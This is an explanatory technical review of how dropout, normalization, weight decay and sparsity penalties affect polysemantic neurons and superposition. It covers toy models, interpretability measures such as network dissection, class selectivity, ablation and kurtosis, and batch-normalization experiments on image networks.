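# How dropout, normalization and other regularization affect neuron polysemanticity

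## Neurons, features and the training choices in question

A neuron in a neural network is polysemantic when it responds to several unrelated properties of the input, and monosemantic when it responds to one. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* mentions vision models with neurons that fire on both poetry and dice. Polysemantic neurons are common in both image and language models, and they make it harder to understand a network by working out the role of each neuron.

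Some routine training choices might make polysemantic neurons more or less common. Dropout switches neurons off at random during training, and normalization rescales their values. Weight decay and sparsity penalties discourage large weights or activations. Engineers adopted these methods to speed up training or to improve performance on data outside the training set (regularization), so any effect on polysemanticity is a side effect.

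### Units, activation vectors and features

A network is a stack of layers. A typical layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, adds a constant (the bias) to each result and applies a nonlinear function, often the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$. Gradient descent adjusts the weights and biases in small steps that lower a loss, the measure of the network's error. Each number a layer outputs is the activation of one unit, or neuron, and the whole list is the layer's activation vector $h$. A layer with 512 units therefore places every input at a point in a 512-dimensional space, with one axis per unit. In a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position of an image, "unit" means one channel, the map of values that one set of weights produces across all positions.

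A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a dog's snout in a picture or the fact that a text is in French. At the AI company Anthropic, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, treated features as directions in activation space. If feature $i$ is present with strength $x_i$ and has direction $w_i$, then

$$h=\sum_i x_i w_i .$$

Some of the evidence for this picture comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words. For example, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the one for "queen". A feature may lie exactly along one unit's axis, in which case that unit's activation is the feature's strength, but the formula doesn't require this alignment.

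To read feature $i$ back, one can take the inner product of $h$ with $w_i$:

$$w_i\cdot h=\|w_i\|^2x_i+\sum_{j\neq i}(w_i\cdot w_j)\,x_j .$$

The first term is the signal. The second is interference from every other active feature whose direction is not perpendicular to $w_i$.

### Rotated, overlapping and copied features

Suppose two features each have their own unit, and both feature directions are then rotated by 45 degrees, so that $w_1=(0.71,\,0.71)$ and $w_2=(-0.71,\,0.71)$. An input with only the first feature gives activations of 0.71 and 0.71, and an input with only the second gives −0.71 and 0.71. In this rotated code, both units respond to both features, so both are polysemantic, but the directions are still perpendicular and no information is lost. If both features are present at strength 1, the activation vector is $(0,\,1.41)$, and its inner products with $w_1$ and $w_2$ are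 both 1, the original feature strengths. In the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use the same 45-degree case to explain that they define superposition on feature directions because a rotation changes what each unit responds to but preserves every inner product between directions.

A task can favour a rotated code, in which units respond to combinations of the input variables. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of multiplying two numbers $x$ and $y$ with a single ReLU layer. The network can approximate $(x+y)^2/4$ and $(x-y)^2/4$ and subtract the second from the first, so its units track $x+y$ and $x-y$. A researcher who varies $x$ and $y$ one at a time will find units that respond to both, even though the problem has only two dimensions.

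When two units represent five features, some of the features' directions must overlap, because a plane has room for only two perpendicular directions. If the five are spaced evenly, like the corners of a pentagon, with the first along the first unit's axis, each direction has an inner product of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two. When only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the activation's inner products with the five directions are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31, even though four features are absent. Subtracting 0.31 from each and applying a ReLU leaves 0.69 for the first feature and zero for the rest. This identifies the right feature but understates its strength.

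This is superposition: the layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, give a formal version for layers with fewer dimensions than there are features. Every feature in the set must have a nonzero inner product with at least one other, and a single decoder must recover each feature's strength to within a tolerance $\varepsilon$:

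$$R_i^2=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(x_i-\hat x_i)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}[x_i]}\;\ge\;1-\varepsilon ,$$

where $\hat x_i$ is the decoder's estimate. The recovery condition rules out layers that merely jumble features together beyond repair.

The last example copies one feature onto four units, with direction $(0.5,\,0.5,\,0.5,\,0.5)$. At strength 1, every unit has an activation of 0.5, and doubling any one activation recovers the feature's strength. The code is redundant, and each unit is monosemantic.

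*Polysemantic Dropout* (2025), which uses dropout to detect unfamiliar inputs to language models, describes redundancy as the distribution of features across neurons and infers that redundancy discourages monosemantic codes. This inference holds only if units are scarce. If a second feature has four units of its own, all eight units stay monosemantic. If it instead shares the first feature's four units, with direction $(0.5,\,-0.5,\,0.5,\,-0.5)$, all four become polysemantic, although the two directions are perpendicular and any three of the units still determine both features. That would be polysemanticity from redundancy without superposition, a possibility that the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) also recognises.

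Superposition implies polysemantic units because, when features outnumber units, they cannot each have their own, which *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) attributes to the pigeonhole principle. But polysemantic units alone do not establish that superposition caused them, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each mechanism contributes to polysemanticity in a trained network. The Alignment Forum writer suspects that superposition accounts for a substantial share, but admits having no concrete demonstration of the alternatives in real models.

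A training method that produces more monosemantic units may have turned a rotated code back onto the unit axes, which loses no information, or it may have made the network drop features until the remaining ones fit. The number of monosemantic units could rise in either case, so it isn't enough to judge the method.

### The privileged basis

Whether features have any reason to line up with units depends on what happens to the activation vector next. Suppose the next layer simply multiplies $h$ by a weight matrix $V$. Choose any invertible matrix $M$, replace $h$ by $Mh$ and replace $V$ by $VM^{-1}$. Since

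$$VM^{-1}Mh=Vh,$$

the network's output and its loss stay exactly the same, while each unit now carries a different mixture of features. A rotation is one such $M$. The loss cannot favour the version with features on the unit axes, because it has the same value for all of them. Elhage and colleagues call this a non-privileged basis. Their examples are word embeddings and the residual stream of a transformer, the running vector to which each of its layers adds a result.

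An elementwise ReLU removes this freedom. Applying the ReLU to the vector $(1,-1)$ gives $(1,0)$, and rotating that by 45 degrees gives $(0.71,\,0.71)$. Rotating first and then applying the ReLU gives $(1.41,\,0)$. No fixed change to the next layer's weights can correct this difference for every input. Those weights can compensate only for reordering the units or rescaling each by a positive factor. This makes the unit axes special directions, so the basis is privileged.

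Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, tested whether this has visible effects. Bird trained autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their own input, and took out every other known source of special directions. Some used the ordinary elementwise tanh, an S-shaped function that commutes only with reorderings and sign flips of the units. Others used

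$$f(h)=\tanh(\|h\|)\,\frac{h}{\|h\|},$$

which commutes with every rotation and agrees with the elementwise version along each unit's axis. With the elementwise function, activations tended to gather in discrete clusters arranged around the special directions. With the other, they stayed spread out. Earlier work, *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025), had built an activation function whose special directions one can rotate at will, and Bird reports that the clusters turned along with them. These are small models, but the control is good: only the activation function changes. Bird lists normalizers, regularizers and optimizers as further possible sources of special directions, which these experiments deliberately excluded.

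A privileged basis encourages features to align with units but does not guarantee it, and the effect can be weak. If two features rarely occur together, a code that mixes them rarely causes errors. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* suggests that explicit regularization or the noise in gradient descent may then outweigh this effect.

### The toy model of superposition

Elhage and colleagues built a small model in which the features are known in advance. The input $x$ is a list of $n$ feature strengths. Each $x_i$ is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The model squeezes the list into $m<n$ dimensions and tries to restore it:

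$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b).$$

Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction $w_i$ of feature $i$. Training minimizes the squared error over many inputs, with a weight $I_i$ for the importance of each feature:

$$L=\sum_x\sum_i I_i\,(x_i-x'_i)^2 .$$

When the model has two dimensions for five features of varying importance, the number of features it represents depends on how sparse they are. If all the features are always active, it represents the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and ignores the other three. At 80% sparsity it represents four, arranged in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it represents all five, arranged as a pentagon. Without the final ReLU, the model never represents more features than it has dimensions.

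An even smaller example from Shi and colleagues shows why sparsity has this effect. It stores two on-off features in a single dimension with directions $+1$ and $-1$, so that $h=x_1-x_2$, and reads them back as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. This recovers both features perfectly unless both are present, when they cancel and appear absent. If each is present independently with probability $q$, the expected squared error is $2q^2$. Storing one feature perfectly and always guessing zero for the other gives an error of $q$. Sharing the dimension therefore gives a lower error whenever $q$ is below one half. At $q=0.05$, the error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.05 without. The nonlinearity is essential because the best linear decoder explains only half the variance of each feature, however sparse they are.

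The larger model works on the same principle. When feature $i$ alone is active, at strength 1, it adds

$$I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot w_j+b_j)^2$$

to the loss for each other feature $j$. Negative overlaps cost nothing, and a negative bias $b_j$ also cancels small positive ones. Inputs with several active features do cause trouble, but sparsity makes them rare. With five features at 90% sparsity, about 41% of inputs contain any feature at all, and four fifths of those contain exactly one.

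Importance decides which features share. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measured the fraction of a dimension that each feature occupies, which they call its capacity:

$$C_i=\frac{(w_i\cdot w_i)^2}{\sum_j (w_i\cdot w_j)^2}.$$

A feature perpendicular to all others has capacity 1, and each feature in the pentagon has capacity 2/5. The capacities add up to at most the number of dimensions. In a related model with squared activations, the most important features each get a whole dimension, less important ones share dimensions, and the least important get none. Features share dimensions only if their kurtosis is above 3, the value for a bell curve. Kurtosis is high for features that are usually zero and occasionally large.

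The toy model has two limits that matter for polysemanticity. First, its hidden vector $h$ passes through no activation function, so replacing $W$ with a rotated $RW$ leaves $W^{\top}W$, and therefore the output, unchanged. The model can show how many features fit into a layer but not whether they align with individual units, although dropout on $h$ would break this rotational symmetry because it acts on each unit separately. Second, the standard version draws its features independently. Prieto and colleagues trained the same kind of autoencoder on which of 10,000 common words appear in passages of Wikipedia text, and found that interference between correlated features can help reconstruction. For example, the presence of "December" contributes to the reconstruction of "Christmas".

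### What each training choice computes

**Dropout** with rate $p$ replaces each activation $h_i$ during training by

$$\tilde h_i=\frac{r_i}{1-p}\,h_i,\qquad r_i=\begin{cases}0&\text{with probability }p\\1&\text{with probability }1-p.\end{cases}$$

Dropout randomly selects which activations to drop at every training step. At $p=0.5$, the default in PyTorch's *Dropout* module, each activation is either set to zero or doubled, so its average stays the same. After training, dropout leaves activations unchanged. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) calls this form "inverted dropout". The original form does not scale the surviving activations during training and instead multiplies all activations by $1-p$ at test time, which has the same effect according to *Survey of Dropout Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2019).

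**Batch normalization** usually acts on a unit's summed input $a_i$, before the nonlinearity:

$$\mathrm{BN}(a_i)=\gamma_i\,\frac{a_i-\mu_i}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\epsilon}}+\beta_i .$$

Here $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i^2$ are the mean and variance of unit $i$ over the mini-batch, the set of examples in a single training step. In convolutional layers they also cover all image positions. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero, and training learns the scale $\gamma_i$ and shift $\beta_i$. If a unit has the values 1 and 3 on a batch of two examples, the normalized values before scale and shift are −1 and 1. After training, fixed estimates for the whole training set replace the batch statistics. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, considered whitening the layer, which would also remove correlations between units. They normalized each unit separately instead because whitening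 takes a lot of computation and is not everywhere differentiable.

**Layer normalization** takes its statistics across the $H$ units of a layer, for one example at a time:

$$\mathrm{LN}(a_i)=\gamma_i\,\frac{a_i-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta_i,\qquad \mu=\frac1H\sum_{j=1}^{H}a_j,\qquad \sigma^2=\frac1H\sum_{j=1}^{H}(a_j-\mu)^2 .$$

Layer normalization turns summed inputs of 2, 4 and 6 to three units into −1.22, 0 and 1.22 before scale and shift. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, stress that the computation is the same in training and at test time. It also works on a single example, which *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) calls convenient for language tasks.

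**Weight decay**, in its basic form, adds the sum of the squared weights to the loss, with a coefficient $\lambda$ that sets its strength:

$$L_{\text{total}}=L+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_k w_k^2 .$$

Here $w_k$ is a single weight. Under plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$, each step multiplies every weight by $1-\eta\lambda$ in addition to applying the usual update.

**An L1 penalty** adds absolute values instead, either of the weights or, as here, of the activations:

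$$L_{\text{total}}=L+\lambda\sum_i |h_i| .$$

An L1 penalty on activations pushes small and large activations toward zero with equal strength. Activations of 3 and 4 give a penalty of $7\lambda$, while 5 and 0 give $5\lambda$, even though the sum of squares is 25 in both cases.

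## How the mixing of neurons is measured

Outside toy models, nobody has a list of a network's features and their directions, so experiments on dropout or normalization rely on proxies for mixing. According to *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026), whether a real unit is judged monosemantic depends on the inputs, the evaluation procedure and how finely concepts are divided. Some proxies change when features rotate away from the unit axes, some when features outnumber units, and some when several units carry the same feature.

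### Network dissection

Several experiments on image networks use network dissection, a procedure that matches single units to labelled visual concepts. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) built it around Broden, an image collection with labels for 1,197 concepts: colours, materials, textures, parts, objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark individual pixels, and one pixel can have several. For example, a pixel on the leg of a black cat is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

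The procedure needs no further training of the network. For each unit $k$, it has six steps:

1. Run every Broden image $x$ through the network and record the unit's activation map.
2. Pool the activations from all positions in all images, and choose the threshold $T_k$ that only the top 0.5% exceed.
3. Enlarge each map to the resolution of the concept labels by bilinear interpolation, which fills in new positions with weighted averages of their neighbours.
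4. Keep the positions where the enlarged map reaches $T_k$. These form the unit's mask, $M_k(x)$.
5. Compare the mask with the pixels $L_c(x)$ that carry the label of concept $c$, using the intersection over union (IoU):

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}.$$

6. Call the unit a detector for $c$ if the IoU is above 0.04. If several concepts pass, keep only the one with the highest IoU as the unit's label.

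The sums in step 5 cover only images with at least one label from the same category (such as textures) as $c$. A layer's score is the number of different labels among its units, which Bau and colleagues call the number of unique detectors. Ten units labeled "dog" add one to this number.

A unit can count as interpretable without being monosemantic. Suppose a unit's mask covers 100 pixels over the whole collection, a concept covers 300, and 20 pixels belong to both. The union has $100+300-20=380$ pixels, so the IoU is $20/380=0.053$. The unit passes, although 80% of its mask lies off the concept. A second, unrelated concept of 300 pixels could cover 19 of the remaining 80 pixels. Its IoU would be $19/381=0.050$, which also passes, but the unit would be labeled only with the first concept.

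A monosemantic unit can also fail the test. Bau and colleagues point out that a unit will score badly if it matches a concept missing from Broden. A unit that matches a very common concept can also score badly, because the size of the mask is fixed in advance. If all 100 pixels of a mask lie on a concept that covers 3,000 pixels, the IoU is only 0.033.

The cut-off of 0.04 is arbitrary. Bau and colleagues report that other values change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks, so the comparisons are more trustworthy than the counts. They also checked the labels against human judgment in AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional layers, conv1 to conv5. Raters had found 194 of the 256 units in conv5 interpretable. For these units, raters accepted 71% of the labels from network dissection and 91% of the descriptions written by people. In conv1, the figures were 37%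 and 82%. The raters saw only the image regions that activated each unit most, so the check provides little evidence about a unit's weaker responses.

### Rotating a layer

Bau and colleagues tested whether a random direction in activation space matches a concept about as often as a unit does, as it would if interpretable directions were common. They used conv5 of an AlexNet that classifies scenes from the Places205 dataset. They drew a random rotation $Q$ of the 256-dimensional space, replaced each activation vector $h$ with $Qh$ and scored the new coordinates as if they were units. The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors than the original. With partial rotations, the count fell as the rotation grew.

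The rotation is invertible, so it loses no information, and the rest of the network could undo it exactly by applying the inverse rotation first. A network can also learn from the rotated activations without being given the inverse. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) used another AlexNet, which was trained on the Places365 scenes and had an accuracy of 50.3%. They froze its convolutional layers and retrained the three fully connected layers from scratch. Accuracy reached 51.9% with the original activations and 51.7% with randomly rotated ones. They also repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on Places365 and one on the object photographs of ImageNet, and interpretability dropped in both.

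These results show that training aligned units with labelled concepts far more often than would happen by chance, and that accuracy gives almost no information about this alignment. As a baseline, about a fifth of the unique detectors remain after a random rotation, so finding some detectors in a layer is not enough to show that training aligned its units with concepts.

The rotation experiments don't show that the original units were monosemantic, since the cut-off admits units with mixed responses. They don't measure superposition either, because a rotation preserves the inner products between feature directions. Rotation can lower the number of unique detectors, but so can other changes, so a drop is weak evidence of rotation. Zhou and colleagues suggest that rotation is why batch normalization reduced the number of detectors, but a layer would also lose unique detectors if it represented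 fewer Broden concepts or used several units for the same one.

### Class selectivity

Class selectivity requires only the labels that the network was trained to predict. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, average a unit's activation over the test images of each class, find the class with the highest average, $\mu_{\max}$, and compare it with the average over all other classes, $\mu_{\text{rest}}$:

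$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}.$$

For averages of 8 and 2, the index is 0.6. The index is 0 if the unit responds equally to all classes and 1 if it responds to only one. This range assumes that activations are never negative, as after a ReLU. In a convolutional network, the calculation first averages the unit's activation over all positions in the image.

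The index measures selectivity for classes rather than features, so it can be too low for a monosemantic unit or too high for a polysemantic one. Suppose a unit detects eyes, and six of the ten classes in a dataset are animals. If the unit responds equally to all six and never to the others, its selectivity is only 0.29, although it is monosemantic. In a dataset of 1,000 classes, a unit that responds equally to butterflies and fire engines, and to no other class, has a selectivity of 0.998, although it is polysemantic. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that a unit with a little information about every class gets a low index, and that they did not study selectivity for features other than classes.

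High values are easy to reach when there are many classes. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) examined 2,239 units from the second fully connected layer of an AlexNet for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The index was above 0.9 for 1,487 of them. Only 14 units were above 0.9 on a stricter measure, the share of a unit's 60 most activating images that belong to a single class.

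Even that measure can mislead. For one unit in the preceding layer, 59 of the top 60 images showed Monarch butterflies, but 72 of the dataset's 1,241 correctly classified Monarch images did not activate it at all. Gale and colleagues conclude that the unit is not a butterfly detector. The missed images don't show that it is polysemantic, because it might respond to a wing pattern that only some of the photographs show clearly. Gale and colleagues found a similar mismatch with network dissection. Three units each had the highest IoU for "bus" in their network, but all scored below 0.75 on the top-60 measure for buses, and one scored zero.

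Newer scores don't use class labels. *DUNE* (2026) adapts two of them from earlier work by Dreyer and colleagues. Both take the 30 images that activate a unit most and turn each into a vector with CLIP, a model that gives similar vectors to images with similar content. "Clarity" is the average similarity between pairs of these vectors. "Polysemanticity" is calculated by dividing the vectors into two clusters and subtracting the similarity of the cluster centres from one. This second score comes closer to the definition of a polysemantic unit, but if the 30 strongest images all show dogs, it won't reflect a slightly weaker response to cars.

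### Removing a unit

Another measure is how much accuracy the network loses when a unit is removed. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) set a unit's weights and bias to zero and recorded the change in accuracy for each class on held-out images. The largest drop for any class is the unit's maximum class-accuracy drop.

The first example in the 2018 ablation experiments is a conv5 unit that responds to beds, in an AlexNet trained to recognize 365 types of scene. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. For more than half of the conv5 units, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. This helps to explain an earlier result from Morcos and colleagues, who found that highly selective units were no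 more important than others to a network's overall performance. In small networks trained on CIFAR-10 images, they were less important than others (a rank correlation of −0.43). In the 2018 experiments, selectivity did predict the largest drop in accuracy on any single class.

Some of the drop is noise. Each scene class had 200 test images, so one changed answer moves its accuracy by half a percentage point, and taking the maximum over 365 classes favors classes that dropped by chance. Zhou, Sun and colleagues therefore removed random directions from the same layer for comparison. Removing a unit caused a clearly larger maximum drop than removing a random direction.

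A smaller maximum drop from removing a single unit can have at least two causes, rotation and redundancy, and the ablation alone cannot distinguish them. If two features each have their own unit, removing one unit erases one feature and leaves the other intact. After a 45-degree rotation, each unit carries part of both features, so removing one halves the inner product that reads back each feature. With redundancy, if four units carry equal copies of one feature, removing one leaves 75% of its signal.

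### Kurtosis and the privileged basis

Kurtosis has already appeared as a property of one feature's values over many inputs. It can also describe how unevenly a single activation vector is spread over its $m$ units. With $\bar h$ for the average activation, the formula is

$$\mathrm{Kurt}(h)=\frac{\frac1m\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)^4}{\left(\frac1m\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)^2\right)^2}.$$

*From Attention to Activation* (2024) uses this version to measure extreme activations in language models. If one unit out of 100 has an activation of 10 and the rest are at zero, the kurtosis is 98. If four units have an activation of 10, it is 23.

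Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, explain why kurtosis is compared with 3, its value for a bell curve. Without a privileged basis, each feature should have a random direction. In a high-dimensional space, the coordinates of a random direction behave like independent draws from a bell curve, and so do the coordinates of a weighted sum of such directions. The average kurtosis over many activation vectors should then be 3, and a higher value implies a privileged basis. They confirmed this on a transformer's residual stream, where kurtosis was far above 3 but fell almost exactly to 3 after a fixed random rotation.

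The inference works in only one direction. A kurtosis of 3 does not rule out a privileged basis, because the features' own activations might follow a bell curve. A high kurtosis also does not show that units are monosemantic. Suppose every unit receives a random mixture of features whose sum follows a bell curve around zero. A ReLU makes the basis privileged and raises the layer's kurtosis to about 5.4, but still no feature lines up with any unit. Kurtosis is more informative in the residual stream, which has no elementwise nonlinearity of its own.

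### Counting features

Superposition is a matter of how many features a layer represents, which none of these unit-level scores directly counts. In the toy model, Elhage and colleagues estimate the number from the weights. A represented feature's direction has a squared length of about 1 and an ignored feature's about 0, so the sum of all squared weights, $\|W\|_F^2$, is roughly the number of represented features. Dividing the number of dimensions by it gives the dimensions per feature:

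$$D^*=\frac{m}{\|W\|_F^2}.$$

Five features of length 1, arranged as a pentagon in two dimensions, give $D^*=0.4$. In a model with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, $D^*$ fell unevenly as the features became sparser, with plateaus at 1 and 1/2. At 1/2, two features share each dimension by pointing in opposite directions.

Rotating the layer leaves $\|W\|_F^2$ unchanged, so $D^*$ doesn't measure whether features align with units. It doesn't identify redundancy either, because it equals 4 both for one feature spread equally over four units and for one feature on a single unit alongside three unused ones. Doubling all the weights also divides $D^*$ by four. The participation ratio in *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) doesn't depend on the scale of the weights. It equals $k$ when $k$ directions have the same length and the others are zero. Some directions must overlap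 if the ratio exceeds the number of dimensions, but if it is lower, they can be perpendicular without having to be.

A later layer may be unable to read features even if their vectors are long. Shi and colleagues therefore propose the packing degree, the largest number of overlapping features that one decoder can recover to a given accuracy, divided by the number of dimensions. For the earlier example of two on-off features that share one dimension, the packing degree is 2 with a ReLU decoder if the features are rare enough, but 0 with a linear decoder if it must recover more than half of each feature's variance. The amount of superposition thus depends partly on the decoder.

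All these counts need the feature directions. For trained networks, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, first estimate them with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small second network that rewrites a layer's activation vector as a weighted sum of learned directions, usually more of them than the layer has units. An L1 penalty keeps most of the weights $z_i$ at zero for any given input. The method then adds up each direction's weight over many inputs and converts the totals into shares $s_i$ that sum to 1. The number of effective features is

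$$F=e^{H},\qquad H=-\sum_i s_i\ln s_i .$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the shares. Three directions with equal shares give $F=3$. With shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the entropy is 1.04 and $F$ is about 2.8. Bereska and colleagues divide $F$ by the number of units and treat a ratio above 1 as superposition. In a layer of two units, the last example has a ratio of 1.4.

The validation of $F$ used 100 toy models that compress 20 features into five units, with sparsity from 0.001 to 0.999. Reference values were computed from each model's weights and compared with estimates from a sparse autoencoder with 40 directions, trained only on the model's activations. The correlation was 0.94, with an uncertainty of 0.02. This is strong evidence that $F$ ranks toy models correctly, but weaker evidence that its absolute values are right, since a count that was always double the true value would have the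 same correlation.

The count also depends on the autoencoder. In networks with 64 hidden units, $F$ levelled off as the number of directions increased, provided the L1 coefficient was at least 0.1. At 0.01, $F$ kept growing because the autoencoder split single features into finer pieces. At 10, the penalty suppressed the features altogether. Bereska and colleagues recommend comparing networks only under identical settings, as they did when they found that $F$ fell under dropout.

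The ratio can also fall below 1 because a few features dominate, even when there is superposition. Suppose four features share three units, with shares of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05. $F$ is then 1.8 and the ratio is 0.6, which would suggest no superposition, but four directions cannot all be perpendicular in three dimensions.

### What each measure detects

The table shows how each measure responds if only one thing changes at a time and the layer keeps its size.

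| Measure | Rotation | Superposition | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique detectors | Falls | Unreliable, because each unit keeps one label | Falls if copies displace other concepts |
| Class selectivity | Usually falls | Unreliable, especially with many classes | No change |
| Maximum class-accuracy drop | Usually falls | Unreliable | Falls |
| Kurtosis | Falls toward 3 if no ReLU follows | Unreliable | Falls |
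| Dimensions per feature | No change | Falls below 1 | Same as for unused units |
| Effective features per unit | No change | Rises above 1 if shares are fairly even | No change unless features disappear |

Combining measures narrows down why a training choice lowers the number of unique detectors. If the number of effective features does not fall, the features have probably rotated away from the unit axes or been copied across several units instead of disappearing. The total number of labelled units, including duplicates, helps separate these two cases because it falls under rotation but can stay high under copying. If the number of effective features also falls, the network may represent less.

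### Word identity in language models

A language model unit that responds to "bank" in sentences about both loans and rivers looks polysemantic, but it might only be detecting the word. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured this effect with 407 nouns and verbs that each have two distinct senses. They paired sentences whose target words had the same or different spelling and the same or different meaning, then compared the activations at those words.

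In all nine models, which had between 110 million and 70 billion parameters, the same word with different meanings produced more similar activations than different words with the same meaning. In the largest, LLaMA-2-70B, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for the former and 0.076 for the latter. The difference generally shrank in deeper layers, where the models had more context, but never disappeared.

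This inflates polysemanticity scores. Among pairs of inputs with ambiguous words that activated supposedly polysemantic units, about 57% shared a word instead of showing two different concepts. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected the scores of GPT-2's units for word identity, an average of 10.4% of the units flagged as polysemantic in each layer lost that status. They consider this a lower bound because they corrected only the 50 strongest word detectors for each word.

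Sparse autoencoders do not remove the problem. Between 18% and 36% of the autoencoder features active on ambiguous words responded about equally to both senses, and a dictionary four times larger made little difference. Each of these may still be a single feature, since the identity of a word is a property of the input like any other. A response to two senses of one word is therefore not evidence of two features.

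Some of these autoencoder features may not detect words. One GPT-2 feature responds to 232 different ambiguous words and is active on 47.5% of all inputs. Ait Hou and Hwa interpret it as encoding word form, but a feature that is active this often can hardly identify a particular word, and it would be expected to respond similarly to both senses anyway. Their test for individual units is stricter, because it also requires a unit to respond differently to one word than to others. Of the GPT-2 units that ranked highest on this test, 67.3% barely distinguished between the two senses.

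## Batch normalization in image networks

The most direct evidence that batch normalization affects single units comes from experiments on AlexNet and other small image networks in 2017 and 2018. Those networks are now mostly of historical interest, but the experiments changed only the normalization, so their results are easier to interpret than comparisons between different models.

### The AlexNet comparison

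Bau and colleagues started with an AlexNet trained on the Places205 scenes for 300,000 steps of 256 images each. They trained the same architecture three more times from new random weights. They also trained one variant with batch normalization at all five convolutional layers and another without dropout. They then used network dissection to count each network's unique detectors.

The three reruns were about 50.0% accurate and had similar numbers of unique detectors. The network with batch normalization was slightly more accurate, at 50.5%, but had markedly fewer unique detectors. Bau and colleagues plot the counts but do not give them in the text, writing only that batch normalization "seems to decrease interpretability significantly".

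Because the reruns agree so well, an unlucky random start probably doesn't explain the drop. Poor training is also an unlikely cause, given the accuracy. But the experiment included only one network with batch normalization, so it doesn't show how much that network's detector count would vary between runs.

The two networks may also have been at different stages of training, because batch normalization speeds up learning. Ioffe and Szegedy used it to match the accuracy of an existing image classifier in 14 times fewer steps. Units can change what they detect during training. Zhou and colleagues describe one AlexNet unit that detected roads before it detected cars, and another that went from roads to airplanes. Counting detectors at several points in training would show whether the gap persists.

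The normalization step itself cannot be responsible for the drop. After training, the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of each unit are fixed numbers, so batch normalization is just a multiplication and an addition. If the unit's summed input is $w_i\cdot u$, where $u$ is the output of the previous layer, then (ignoring the small constant $\epsilon$)

$$\gamma_i\,\frac{w_i\cdot u-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}+\beta_i=\Big(\frac{\gamma_i}{\sigma_i}w_i\Big)\cdot u+\Big(\beta_i-\frac{\gamma_i\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\Big).$$

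The right-hand side is an ordinary unit with different weights and a different bias. For example, with $\gamma_i=2$, $\sigma_i=4$, $\mu_i=3$ and $\beta_i=1$, the weights are halved and the bias is −0.5. Rewriting every unit this way turns the trained network into an AlexNet without batch normalization, and each unit keeps its activations and label. Batch normalization must therefore have lowered the number of detectors by changing which weights gradient descent found.

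### Class selectivity and ablation

Morcos and colleagues found related effects with different measures. They trained 11-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, and compared four networks with batch normalization to four without. Many units in the networks without it had high class selectivity. With batch normalization, selectivity was substantially lower, but the mutual information between a unit's activation and the class was higher. This is the amount by which knowing the activation $h_i$ reduces uncertainty about the class $c$:

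$$I(h_i;c)=H(c)-H(c\mid h_i),$$

where $H(c)$ is the entropy of the class and $H(c\mid h_i)$ is the average entropy that remains once the activation is known.

Suppose there are ten equally common classes. A unit that is on for one class and off for the other nine has a selectivity of 1 and carries 0.47 bits of information about the class. A unit that is on for five classes has a selectivity of 0.38 but carries 1 bit. So if batch normalization made units respond to more classes, we would expect lower selectivity and higher mutual information. Like the eye detector in the earlier example, these units need not be polysemantic.

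The networks without batch normalization also had many dead units, which never activate and carry no information. These units may explain part of the difference in mutual information. They don't explain the difference in selectivity, because Morcos and colleagues assign them a selectivity index of 0, which lowers the average for the networks without batch normalization.

They also removed units in random order by setting more and more activations to zero. Accuracy fell consistently less in the networks with batch normalization. Dead units again cannot be the reason, because removing them does not reduce accuracy, so they would make the networks without batch normalization look more robust. Redundancy would explain the robustness but not the lower selectivity, since copying a feature onto more units does not make them less selective. A code that spreads information about each class over many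 mixed units would explain both results.

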